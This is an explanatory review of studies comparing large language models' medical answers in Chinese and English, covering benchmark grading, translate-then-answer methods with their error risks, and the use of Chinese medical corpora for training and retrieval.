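Models can do much worse on completeness than on accuracy. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored answers against criteria drawn from doctors' replies in English and Chinese online medical communities. GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 37.5% on accuracy criteria and 49.6% on completeness criteria. For the Chinese medical model Baichuan M3, the rates were 44.0% and 64.0%. These rates combine 1,568 English and 1,188 Chinese cases, so they don't show whether the answers were worse in either language.

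### How grading can create a language gap

HealthBench's criteria are in English, which may put answers in other languages at a disadvantage. In exploratory checks for *Judging the Judges* (2026), English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers. Translating the criteria into Spanish raised the average score of the Spanish answers.

Scores also depend on who grades the answers. On 30 HealthBench questions, both models that Yang and colleagues tested scored lower in English than in five other languages, but GPT-5.5 graded the English answers and medical experts graded the rest. In *HealMed*, having experts revise the translated questions changed free-text scores most in Chinese, by an average of 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Some of the test's differences between languages were about that small.

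Even well-translated criteria can be wrong for another country. An answer for a user in Japan should give the Japanese emergency number, 119, but a translated criterion may require a foreign one. Hisada and colleagues had physicians adapt 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, then graded 18 models on the adapted version and on a plain translation. The models ranked similarly on the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But on the criteria changed in the adaptation, 17.7% of the verdicts differed, compared with 7.3% when the researchers simply repeated the grading. A Chinese translation of HealthBench would probably have the same problem.

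### GPT-3.5 in English and Chinese

In *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) put 2,070 health questions to GPT-3.5 in English, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi. The questions came from three English collections that include expert answers, and the researchers machine-translated them into the other languages. GPT-3.5 then compared each of its answers with the expert's. The table combines the three collections.

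| GPT-3.5's answer compared with the expert's | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| More comprehensive and appropriate | 89.7% | 77.2% |
| Less comprehensive and appropriate | 5.7% | 11.7% |
| Neither similar nor contradictory | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Contradictory | 0.5% | 3.2% |

GPT-3.5 contradicted the expert 66 times in Chinese and 11 times in English. The set of questions about medicines accounted for 48 of the contradictions in Chinese and 5 of those in English. This could be because the model has trouble matching Chinese drug names to facts it learned in English, but the study did not test this.

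Because GPT-3.5 graded itself, these figures are uncertain, especially in Chinese. Medical experts checked about 100 of its labels in each language and agreed with 94.2% of them in English but only 77.6% in Chinese. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 was also worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in Chinese, scoring 0.73 on the largest collection, compared with 0.85 in English, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Worse grading may therefore explain some of the apparent decline in its Chinese answers.

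Jin and colleagues also asked each question ten times to measure how much the answers varied. With randomness at its lowest setting, a word-by-word comparison gave a similarity of 0.92 in English and 0.85 in Chinese, where 1 means identical. A comparison of overall meaning gave 0.97 and 0.96 on one of the collections. The Chinese answers therefore varied more in wording, but not much more in meaning. GPT-3.5 failed the CNMLE in nearly every study, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

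### Eleven models on consumer health questions

A more recent comparison, *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller difference. It tested 11 models in May 2025 on 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. One bilingual clinical expert translated the questions from English into Chinese, and another translated them back as a check.

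When the models received only the question, they answered correctly 95.27% of the time in English (78 errors in 1,650 answers) and 93.82% of the time in Chinese (102 errors in 1,650 answers).

The article describes this as a "precisely null language main effect", because its statistical analysis gave a coefficient of 0.00 for language. But that coefficient describes only one of the 11 models. In simplified form, the analysis fits the equation

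log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁(English) + β₂(model) + β₃(model × English) + terms for the prompt.

The researchers used ChatGLM, Chinese and the plain question as reference categories. For ChatGLM and a plain question, every term after β₁ is zero, so β₁ is the difference between ChatGLM's English and Chinese results. According to the study's table, ChatGLM got 138 of the 150 questions right in each language, so β₁ had to be zero however the other ten models performed.

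The totals are better evidence, and they suggest a small advantage for English. The difference of 24 errors would have a p-value of about 0.07 if all the answers were independent, but this is only a rough guide because every model answered the same 150 questions. The advantage disappeared with a second prompt, which told the models to answer as a committee of experts and produced accuracy of 91.45% in English and 91.82% in Chinese. The study's own overall test found no significant effect of language (P = 0.41).

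These results can't rule out a larger gap on harder questions. More than 90% of answers were correct, which left little room for differences to show (a ceiling effect), and a guess had a 50% chance of being right. The questions were also originally in English, so they may not reflect what people in China ask. Six of the models could search the web, so their answers may have depended on search results as well as training.

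**Ratings of the explanations.** Two bilingual clinical experts also rated each answer from 1 to 10 on three qualities:

- comprehensiveness, meaning whether it gave enough explanation, context and caveats
- precision, meaning whether it kept to the question without irrelevant or invented material
- understandability, meaning whether it was clear to someone without medical training.

The article reports differences between English and Chinese of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 points on these ratings, but these too apply only to ChatGLM. Another model's difference is the sum of ChatGLM's difference and that model's own term. For DeepSeek's understandability, the sum is 0.02 − 0.73 = −0.71, which matches its average ratings of 7.22 in English and 7.92 in Chinese. DeepSeek's explanations were rated less understandable in English than in Chinese, the reverse of the usual gap.

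The difference in these ratings between languages was not clearly larger or smaller for any other model than for ChatGLM, so large gaps in explanation quality are unlikely. Smaller gaps are possible, because the margin of error for such a comparison was about half a point. The experts also knew which language they were reading, which could have affected their ratings.

### Can reasoning be weaker when the diagnosis is right?

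The best test compares English with French. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 180 short patient cases from 16 specialties. Two physicians translated the cases from French into English, then rated each model's diagnosis and reasoning on an 18-point scale.

The table shows how many points higher the models scored in English. Asterisks mark differences that were significant after correcting for testing five models.

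| What the physicians rated | Maximum | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | BioMistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | 3 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11* | 0.10 |
| Use of the facts in the case | 5 | 0.04 | 0.15* | 0.09 | 0.26* | 0.19 |
| Accuracy of added medical knowledge | 3 | 0.06* | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.17* | 0.11 |
| Mention of other possible diagnoses | 1 | 0.00 | 0.08* | 0.13* | 0.14* | 0.03 |
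| Logical structure | 4 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16* | 0.17* | 0.21* |
| Expression | 2 | 0.06* | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06* | 0.14* |
| Total | 18 | 0.08 | 0.37* | 0.49* | 0.91* | 0.78* |

Four of the five models did significantly better overall in English, but Llama was the only model whose final diagnoses were significantly better. GPT-4-Turbo received the point for other possible diagnoses in 78% of ratings in English and 65% in French. Without these alternatives, a doctor may not think to rule out a more dangerous diagnosis.

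The contrast between reasoning and diagnosis is less sharp than the asterisks suggest. The diagnosis is worth only 3 points, so any difference there will look small. In French, GPT-4-Turbo lost about 3% of the available points for reasoning and expression and 2% of those for the diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 2% and less than 1%, respectively. DeepSeek-R1's results are the clearest sign that answers lose depth without losing accuracy, but the loss is small.

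The ratings are also uncertain. The two physicians hardly agreed on whether an answer mentioned the right alternatives (kappa 0.12), and French physicians may judge French prose more strictly. The statistical tests could detect an advantage in English but not one in French.

o3 showed no overall effect of language, but its median score was the full 18 points in both languages, which left little room for a difference. Bazoge and colleagues tested o3 and DeepSeek-R1 in July 2025 and the other three models almost a year earlier. The two models from the later round had the smallest gaps, so the problem may be shrinking.

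Studies in other languages also suggest that depth can suffer more than accuracy. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (2025) reports consistent performance across ten languages, using 4,917 cases. But in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, only 22.5% of the clues that models picked out from Korean psychiatric notes pointed to the patient's main diagnosis, compared with 36.1% when the notes were translated into English. Some of the other clues were accurate but irrelevant, such as a history of common physical illnesses.

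### Free-text tests written in Chinese

The closest Chinese counterpart to HealthBench is *ClinConsensus*, for which Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba recruited physicians in China. It has 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria that an answer either meets or does not. Of the 11 models, GPT-5.2 met the most criteria (52.1%) and Grok 4.1 Fast met the fewest (39.6%).

The main score gives no credit for the first nine criteria, so that an answer can't do well by making a few scattered points. If an answer meets *s* criteria, its score is

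max(0, *s* − 9)/21.

An answer that meets 15 of the 30 criteria scores 6/21, or about 29%. The threshold comes from a trial in which physicians answered 285 of the cases and met an average of 10.2 criteria. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, at 32.9%, followed by Baichuan M3 at 27.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 26.9%.

These Chinese answers were weakest on the details of the case. On average, the models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the particular patient's care. In one case, a cancer patient on immunotherapy had suspected lung inflammation, a known side effect of the treatment, and all 11 models left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps.

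The low scores partly reflect how Zheng and colleagues built and graded the test. They removed cases on which three earlier models had done well, and the main grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than physicians. On a sample of answers, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for two groups of physicians.

*QuarkMedBench* uses 20,821 real questions from Chinese internet users, which average about 12 characters. GPT-5 scored highest with 79.8%, and the best Chinese model, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, scored 74.5%. Limiting answers to 1,000 words lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 74.6% to 62.5% but raised GPT-5's to 82.2%. A model that writes longer answers in one language than in another could therefore score differently in the two languages even if its medical knowledge is the same in both.

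Neither test has an English version, so they can't show whether the same models would give fuller answers in English, but they do allow a comparison between American and Chinese models. If training mostly on English text made Chinese answers shallow, American models should do worse than Chinese ones, but an OpenAI model came first on both tests. OpenAI's models may have had an advantage, since GPT-5 helped to produce the *QuarkMedBench* criteria and GPT-5.1 graded *ClinConsensus*. When a grader based on Alibaba's Qwen3 and trained on physicians' judgements scored the *ClinConsensus* answers instead, two of the top three models stayed the same.

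## Does translating a medical question into English help?

Translating a Chinese medical question into English helps models that are weak in Chinese, but it does little for the strongest models and sometimes lowers their scores. The benefit is much larger for lower-resource languages such as Swahili and Zulu. It is smallest for questions about Chinese guidelines and practice, because translation can't supply facts the model never learned.

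Researchers call the method translate-then-answer. It has three steps:

1. A separate translation system, or the model itself, puts the question into English.
2. The model answers the English question.
3. The translator puts the answer back into Chinese. (Multiple-choice tests skip this step, because the letter of the answer is the same in both languages.)

Each step can lose information. Suppose a mother in Shanghai writes that her child has 上火, weighs 30斤 and has already taken some 美林, and asks how much more is safe. 上火, literally "rising fire", is an everyday term for complaints such as a sore throat or mouth ulcers, and English has no equivalent. A translator might write "fever", which is a different problem. A 斤 is half a kilogram, so the child weighs 15 kg. If the translation says 30 kg, a dose calculated from that weight will be double the correct one. 美林 is a Chinese brand of children's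 ibuprofen, which a model may not recognise if the translator only transliterates it as "Meilin".

In the second step, the model receives only the English text. Nothing in it shows that the family lives in China, so the model may recommend an American product or give the American emergency number. In the third step, the translator has to preserve the dose, the units and every "not". It may also leave a warning temperature in Fahrenheit, which is of little use to someone with a Celsius thermometer.

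The choice of translator matters too. A general translation system may handle medical terms poorly and replace a technical word with a vague everyday one. A model that translates the question itself still relies on the weak Chinese that translation was meant to work around, so if it misreads the question, the English will contain the same mistake. *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, in which the models translated Korean notes themselves, sorts translation errors into misinterpretations, omissions and additions. Omissions are probably the hardest for a user to notice, because the English can read well without the missing words.

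### How many damaged questions cancel the benefit?

Let *d* be the share of questions that translation damages. *E* is the model's accuracy on sound English versions, and *D* is its accuracy on damaged ones. Then

accuracy after translation = (1 − *d*) × *E* + *d* × *D*.

Suppose a model correctly answers 86% of questions in Chinese, 90% when they are accurately translated into English and 40% when they are mistranslated. If the translator mistranslates 5% of the questions, accuracy after translation is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 = 87.5%, a gain of 1.5 points over Chinese. If it mistranslates 10%, accuracy is 85%, which is lower than in Chinese. Translation improves accuracy only if the translator mistranslates fewer than 8% of the questions.

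The break-even share is (*E* − *C*)/(*E* − *D*), where *C* is the accuracy on the original questions. The table gives this share for four invented cases.

| | Original language | Sound English | Damaged English | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, Chinese | 86% | 90% | 40% | 8% |
| Weaker model, Chinese | 60% | 75% | 35% | 37.5% |
| Weaker model, Zulu | 40% | 75% | 35% | 87.5% |
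| Strong model, Chinese guidelines | 75% | 75% | 40% | 0% |

The smaller a model's language gap, the better the translator must be for translation to help. In practice, *E* and *D* are hard to measure. Translators probably damage questions with rare terms most often, and those questions may be difficult in any language, so a model's average English score on another test is only a rough guide to *E*.

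The last row shows that translation can't supply a fact the model never learned. This fits the radiation oncology examination, where English raised GPT-5's score by only about one point.

### Early results with small models

Translate-then-answer worked well for small models with weak Chinese. In *NatLan*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested it on 14,079 general-knowledge questions in 57 subjects, which experts had translated from English into Chinese. The models either answered in Chinese or received an English translation from one of three sources. In the NatLan method, GPT-4o-mini translated the questions, using five examples and an instruction to act as a specialist in the subject. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four 7-billion-parameter models.

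| | Chinese | Translated by the model itself | Translated by Google | Translated by GPT-4o-mini | Original English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 55.7 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
| Mistral 0.3 | 41.2 | 46.0 | 55.5 | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| Llama 2 | 18.8 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 32.3 | 35.0 |

Both outside translators raised every model's score by more than 7 points. Llama 2 did worse when it translated the questions itself, which Li and colleagues attribute to translation errors that carried over into the answers. Its score in Chinese was below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to return a usable answer. Some of its gain from outside translation therefore probably came from better formatting.

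The test favours translation because the questions were first written in English. A perfect translator would restore the original wording, which the models may also have seen in training. Even so, Phi-3-small scored 4.4 points lower on GPT-4o-mini's translations than on the original English. If it guessed on damaged questions, about 9% of all the questions were damaged, either when experts translated them into Chinese or when GPT-4o-mini translated them back. That much damage would be enough to cancel the strong model's gain in the first example above.

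Lost technical terms may explain part of this. In one chemistry question, ordinary translation turned "completely combusted" into "completely burned". GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of translations and rated its own best at keeping such terms, followed by Google's and then Phi-3-small's. The accuracy scores have the same order, but the ranking is weak evidence because GPT-4o-mini was rating its own translations.

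### Do newer models gain from English?

Texts first written in Chinese are a fairer test, because translating them into English can't restore an English original. *MedFact* contains 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half of them with a single factual error for the model to find. It also tested two models on an English translation: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a reasoning version of Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Recall is the share of the errors that a model finds and locates correctly. Precision falls when it flags texts that contain no error. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

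| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chinese | 0.4828 | 0.8752 | 0.6223 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 0.5286 | 0.9317 | 0.6745 |
| Doubao, Chinese | 0.6307 | 0.7344 | 0.6786 |
| Doubao, English | 0.5952 | 0.8483 | 0.7000 |

Gemini improved on both measures. Doubao gained less overall and lost precision. Its rates imply that in English it found about 120 more of the 1,058 errors but wrongly flagged about 155 more of the 1,058 correct texts. A mistranslated term can make a correct text incorrect, which would explain some of these false alarms, but Gemini had fewer false alarms in English.

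This is the best evidence that English can help a strong model with Chinese medical material, but it covers only two models, and finding an error in a text is a different task from answering a patient. Gemini was also poor at distinguishing correct texts from incorrect ones, which the F1 scores don't reflect. Even in English, it flagged roughly 80% of the correct texts as containing errors.

Translating a question into Chinese can help more than translating it into English. *CoT-X* (2025) tested eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families on 7,501 questions from Japanese licensing examinations for doctors, pharmacists, nurses and seven other health professions. Average accuracy was 55.3% on Chinese translations, 51.4% on English translations and 51.2% on the original Japanese. For the largest Qwen3 model, translating from Japanese into English lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.3%,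 while translating into Chinese raised it to 82.3%.

*CoT-X* suggests that Chinese did well because it expresses more meaning per token. It may matter more that both model families come from Chinese companies. By Takase and Honda's estimate, Qwen3 was trained on nearly 60 times as much Chinese as Japanese. But it was trained on even more English, so the amount of text can't fully explain the result. Many medical terms also have the same or similar characters in Japanese and Chinese, so a translator can carry them over almost unchanged. The averages include some very weak models (in both Japanese and Chinese, the smallest scored below the 20% expected from guessing), so the result for the largest Qwen3 model is more informative.

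Translation reduces accuracy most when the answer depends on where the user lives. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, such as which flowers suit a particular Chinese festival. With reasoning and web search turned on, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.48% of the questions correctly in the original 14 languages and 36.40% in English translation.

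Lin and colleagues suggest that translation weakens the cultural context that the original language conveys. The question writers had deliberately left out explicit clues about the country, so the language was often a hint. English wording may also have led the web search to less relevant pages. The questions are not medical, but the same could happen when a patient in China asks which vaccines a baby needs. A translator could avoid part of the problem by adding that the user lives in China.

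### Errors in medical translation

A fluent, almost entirely correct medical translation can still be dangerous. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) instructs its translator to preserve every negation, number, unit and abbreviation. A separate check looks for leftover English words, English spellings of drug names, and terms that refer to a different medical concept. The last kind of error is the most dangerous because a reader who can't see the original has no reason to suspect it.

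Some of the clearest Chinese examples come from an older version of Google Translate. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) used it to translate an emergency department's discharge instructions. Human translators then translated the results back into English.

- **Negation.** "Hold the kidney medicine", which tells the patient to stop taking it for now, became an instruction to keep taking it. Clinicians rated this error as potentially life-threatening.
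- **Abbreviations.** "ED", for emergency department, became "education department".
- **Drug names and doses.** In a list of three medicines, the name Valium disappeared, leaving an instruction to take 5 mg of something for muscle spasms every eight hours.

Translating Chinese medical questions into English carries particular risks. 甲亢 and 甲减 are common abbreviations for an overactive and an underactive thyroid, so a mistake in one character reverses the diagnosis. Units also differ. A fasting blood glucose of 7 suggests diabetes in millimoles per litre, the unit used in China, but would be life-threateningly low in milligrams per decilitre, the American unit. Some symptoms have no exact English name. 胸闷 can mean tightness in the chest or a feeling of not getting enough air, which a doctor might investigate differently.

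Traditional Chinese medicine is even harder to translate because some of its terms have different meanings in modern medicine. 伤寒 means typhoid fever in modern medicine, but in traditional medicine it covers a broad group of illnesses attributed to cold. A translator who picks the wrong meaning causes the model to draw on the wrong body of knowledge. This may be one reason all eight models that Zhao and colleagues tested on traditional medicine did better in Chinese than in English.

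Translations of ancient Greek medical texts offer a rough comparison. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts checked three commercial models' translations of the physician Galen. On a strict scale that fails any translation with a critical error, 87% of passages from an explanatory text passed, but only 43% from a text about drugs. The critical errors clustered around terms rare in surviving Greek literature, such as the names of body parts and diseases. The explanatory text already had a published translation, which the models may have seen, so the gap can't be attributed to vocabulary alone. Chinese herbal texts are far more plentiful online than Galen's, but the names of uncommon herbs and prescriptions may cause similar errors.

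### How often are the errors harmful?

Most measurements come from American hospitals that translate patient instructions from English into Chinese. They are therefore more relevant to the third step of translate-then-answer, translating the English answer back for the patient, than to the first, translating the question into English. Besides the work of Khoong and colleagues, they include *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), which tested a Microsoft translation system, and *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues), which compared ChatGPT-4 with a newer version of Google Translate.

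| Study | Translator | Errors in Chinese | Potentially harmful errors in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoong and colleagues | Google Translate, before 2019 | 19% of sentences | 8% of sentences |
| Martos and colleagues | Microsoft's Azure AI Translator | – | 52% of sections (20% for professional translators) |
| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate | at most 10% of sentences | at most 6% of instruction sets |

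The last column mixes percentages of sentences with percentages of whole sets of instructions. The 8% in the first row is a share of sentences, 50 of which were potentially harmful across 100 sets, so a patient's chance of receiving at least one such sentence was higher than 8%. Potentially harmful errors in Chinese were more common in sentences about medication, affecting 13 of 82 (16%). The review *Beyond translation* explains that the 6% for the newer tools is a share of whole sets, so the improvement appears to be large.

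The much higher figure from Martos and colleagues, 52%, has several likely causes. They counted any error that could delay care, such as an unintelligible phrase in a list of reasons to call a doctor. They also divided the instructions into sections of 30 to 80 words, each of which had several chances to contain an error. The graders, professional translators who did not know who had translated each text, found clinically important errors in 20% of the professional work too. The comparison with professionals, who did much better than the Microsoft system, is therefore more informative than the 52% alone. The hospital had chosen that system, which was not a large language model, partly because staff feared that a language model would invent content.

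A language model did better in a fourth hospital study, but not well enough to be used without human editing. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, professional translators, and GPT-4o followed by professional editing. Linguists, clinicians and family members rated translations of 20 texts without knowing how each was produced. In Chinese, they preferred GPT-4o's unedited version only 13.6% of the time and generally rated it below the professional one. The edited version was similar in quality to the professional one, and a translation took an average of 7.4 minutes to produce instead of 18.8.

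The most recent models score very well at medical translation, but on a test that can miss dangerous errors. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 medical documents into eight languages, including Chinese, and then back into English. The program LaBSE scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, with 1 meaning identical. The models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99 across all the languages, and using a different model to translate back into English made almost no difference.

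These scores show that the general meaning survived. But LaBSE is an embedding model, and it can rate two texts as very similar even when they differ by a "not" or a digit. A capable model may also repair a mistake when it translates the text back. No human rated the translations for potential harm, so the study's results can't be compared with the rates in the table. The documents were standard leaflets on cancer and vaccines, which are much tidier than a doctor's hurried notes.

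### When is translation worth using?

Whether translation helps depends mostly on the language. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics problems in their original languages and in English translations by GPT-4.1. Translation raised its accuracy from 20.3% to 36.0% in Zulu and from 25.3% to 35.5% in Swahili, but only from 36.8% to 37.9% in Chinese. After translation, the model scored about the same on all three, so its main difficulty in Zulu and Swahili had been understanding the question. It already understood Chinese well enough that translation barely helped. The gains could be smaller for medical questions, which depend more on knowledge and exact terms.

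Translation systems also tend to be weaker in the languages where they are most needed. In *HealMed*, for example, scores changed most in Thai, Swahili and Zulu when experts revised the machine-translated medical questions. But if a model performs much better in English, translation can still help despite many errors.

A model can also learn to request a translation only when necessary. Kang and Kim had their model try each training problem four times in the original language and four times with an English translation. They counted translation as useful if it led to at least two more correct answers. During training, the model received a small bonus for requesting a useful translation and a small penalty for an unnecessary one. It learned to request translations mostly for lower-resource languages, including Zulu and Yoruba, which were not in its training problems. Its average accuracy was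 8.4 points higher than that of a model trained similarly without a translator.

They also found that a model's reasoning often includes doubts about what the question means, but its final answer is then worded confidently. A patient who sees only the final answer would not know about those doubts.

Other researchers keep the original question alongside the translation. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) compares using the original alone, English alone and both together, and uses the model's confidence to decide which questions need English support. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) has a model reason about a medical question separately in English and in the local language, then combines the medical concepts from both. With either method, the model can still read the original wording of a brand name or symptom that the translator got wrong. Models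 that already reason mostly in English, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, do something similar by default, so a separate translation helps them less.

Translating a Chinese medical question into English is therefore most worthwhile when the model is small or older and handles Chinese poorly, a capable outside translator is available, and the answer is the same everywhere, such as how a common drug works. With a leading model, the original Chinese is the better default. GPT-4o probably gained a few points from English on several sets of licensing questions, but it scored slightly lower in English in the study by Yao and colleagues, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost more than 4 points on the radiation oncology examination. For questions about Chinese guidelines, regulations or traditional medicine, translation adds a risk of error and is unlikely to improve the answer.

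## Can Chinese medical texts in training or retrieval close the gap?

Chinese medical texts can supply facts that translation can't, but their effect on exam scores depends on the method and the model. In the best-controlled comparison, further training on medical text raised Chinese scores by 1 to 6 points. Models from 2023 scored 5 to 19 points higher when given textbook passages and similar solved questions. Newer general models score higher still without this help, so these texts probably matter most now for facts that are new, rare or specific to China.

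### Three ways to supply the knowledge

Suppose a hospital wants a model to give the dose in a new Chinese guideline. It could continue the model's pre-training on text that includes the guideline, which may store the dose in the model's parameters. It could instead fine-tune the model on questions and answers, which also changes the parameters but uses far less text and mainly teaches the model how to answer.

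The third way is retrieval. When a doctor asks a question, a search program finds the relevant passage and adds it to the prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, so the program has to find the passage again the next time a doctor needs it.

| | What changes | Main cost | If the guideline changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training | Parameters | Billions of tokens of text, days or weeks of computing | Train again |
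| Tuning on questions and answers | Parameters | Reliable example answers | Write new examples and tune again |
| Retrieval | Only the prompt | A search system, and a longer prompt for every question | Replace the document |

### A medical corpus in six languages

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards building multilingual language model for medicine*, collected about 25.5 billion tokens of medical text in English, Chinese, Japanese, French, Russian and Spanish. Most of it came from a general web collection, and most of the rest came from textbooks. A program searched the web collection for 200 medical terms per language and kept text in which enough different terms appeared close enough together.

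The Hugging Face page for *MMedC*, a multilingual medical corpus, lists 10.56 billion English tokens and 4.74 billion Chinese ones. Chinese makes up about 19% of the whole corpus, a much larger share than in most general corpora. But 4.74 billion tokens is only about 1% of the Chinese text that Llama 3.1 was probably trained on.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on this corpus in about 20 days, using eight A100 chips. They then tuned models with and without this extra training on the same 45,048 examination questions and tested them on 8,518 others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

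| | Chinese, without the corpus | Chinese, with it | Six-language average, without it | Six-language average, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | 64.62 | 70.49 | 45.67 | 55.01 |
| InternLM 2 | 77.55 | 80.01 | 58.59 | 67.30 |
| Llama 3 | 78.23 | 79.25 | 62.79 | 67.75 |

Both versions of each model had the same tuning, so the extra medical text probably caused the difference. Models that started with higher scores gained less in Chinese. Llama 3 gained only one point, and with tuning that adjusts only a small set of parameters, its Chinese score fell from 70.11% to 69.41%. The average rose more than the Chinese score, partly because Llama 3 gained 13.6 points in Japanese, although that test had only 199 questions.

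The language of the medical text also mattered. When Qiu and colleagues used only the English textbooks, Llama 3's average fell from 62.79% to 61.39%. Adding about 2 billion tokens from textbooks and websites in the other five languages raised it to 64.40%, and adding the web text raised it to 67.75%. This fits Takase and Honda's finding that further training on Japanese text improved a model's knowledge of Japan.

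Tuning on examination questions may have had a larger effect than the corpus. Even without the corpus, the tuned Llama 3 scored 78.23% in Chinese, compared with 75.07% for GPT-4 without tuning. In English, GPT-4 led by 14 points. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, is unlikely to contain more Chinese medical knowledge than GPT-4, so tuning on questions from the same collection as the test probably explains its lead in Chinese.

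### Retrieving textbook passages for the CNMLE

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Leverage External Knowledge to Extend Clinical Insight*, tested retrieval on 494 questions from the 2022 examination. Their system works as follows:

1. It splits 53 standard Chinese medical textbooks into 68,962 short passages.
2. It combines the question with each of the five answer options in turn, and finds the best-matching passage for each.
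3. It searches a bank of 381,149 solved questions for similar ones.
4. It gives the model the five passages, the similar questions with their answers, and the new question.

The search program, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It suits examination questions, which use textbook terms, but it could miss the right passage if a patient uses an everyday word for a symptom.

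| | Unaided | With textbook passages | With solved questions | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.01% | 61.94% | 63.56% | 70.04% |
| GPT-4 | 69.23% | 71.66% | 81.58% | 82.59% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 49.39% | 49.80% | 52.43% | 57.29% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 55.87% | 58.50% | 57.49% | 61.33% |

The textbooks supplied facts that GPT-3.5 could not recall, raising its score on plain knowledge questions from 49% to 69%, but on patient cases only from 52% to 58%. When GPT-3.5 wrote its own explanation of each option instead of using the textbooks, its overall score was 48.79%. The textbooks contain about 9 million tokens, roughly one five-hundredth of the Chinese text in the corpus of Qiu and colleagues, so retrieval can work with far less text than further pre-training.

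Retrieved passages can also mislead a model. With textbook passages alone, Baichuan2-7B's score on patient cases fell from 49.5% to 45.7%. A case mentions many symptoms, so a search for matching words may well return a passage about the wrong disease.

GPT-4 gained much more from solved questions than from textbooks. Adding the textbooks to the solved questions gave it only five more correct answers. Randomly chosen solved questions gave GPT-3.5 almost no benefit, so the solved questions probably helped because they tested the same facts as the examination questions. Wu and colleagues collected the question bank before the 2022 examination, so it could not contain the new questions unless the examiners had reused old ones. A patient's question will rarely match a solved question so closely, so the gain outside examinations would probably be smaller.

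Newer models have surpassed these results. Liao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored about 85% on the 2022 exam without retrieval, higher than GPT-4 with both aids. Textbook passages would probably add little to such a model's exam score.

Retrieval is better suited to guidelines, because they may be newer than a model's training data or appear in few documents. The textbook experiment did not test retrieval of guidelines. The ECLeKTic results showed that a model can use the right document very well, but a hospital's search program would first have to find that document, and favour the Chinese guideline where it differs from the American one.

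### Do Chinese medical models beat general ones?

The first Chinese medical models relied mainly on tuning. According to *MedFact*, HuaTuo is a Llama model tuned on Chinese medical instructions, and HuatuoGPT was tuned on ChatGPT answers and real-world data. *Benchmarking Chinese Medical LLMs* (2025) found that the leading Chinese medical models still had weaknesses in medical knowledge, complex reasoning and safety.

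*Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a model with 14 billion parameters that the Chinese company Baichuan trained from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, including 12 trillion in English and 4 trillion in Chinese. The company compiled a medical database of more than a trillion tokens from guidelines, textbooks, papers and other sources. Baichuan-M1 has no base model to compare it with, so the closest comparison is with Qwen2.5-14B, a general model of the same size.

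| | Baichuan-M1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMExam (Chinese) | 80.1% | 77.7% | 82.7% | 78.0% |
| Chinese paediatrics | 78.5% | 74.7% | 84.8% | 78.5% |
| Chinese internal medicine | 83.4% | 86.1% | 87.2% | 83.4% |
| Chinese general practice | 87.1% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
| United States licensing questions | 78.0% | 67.2% | 76.7% | 87.1% |

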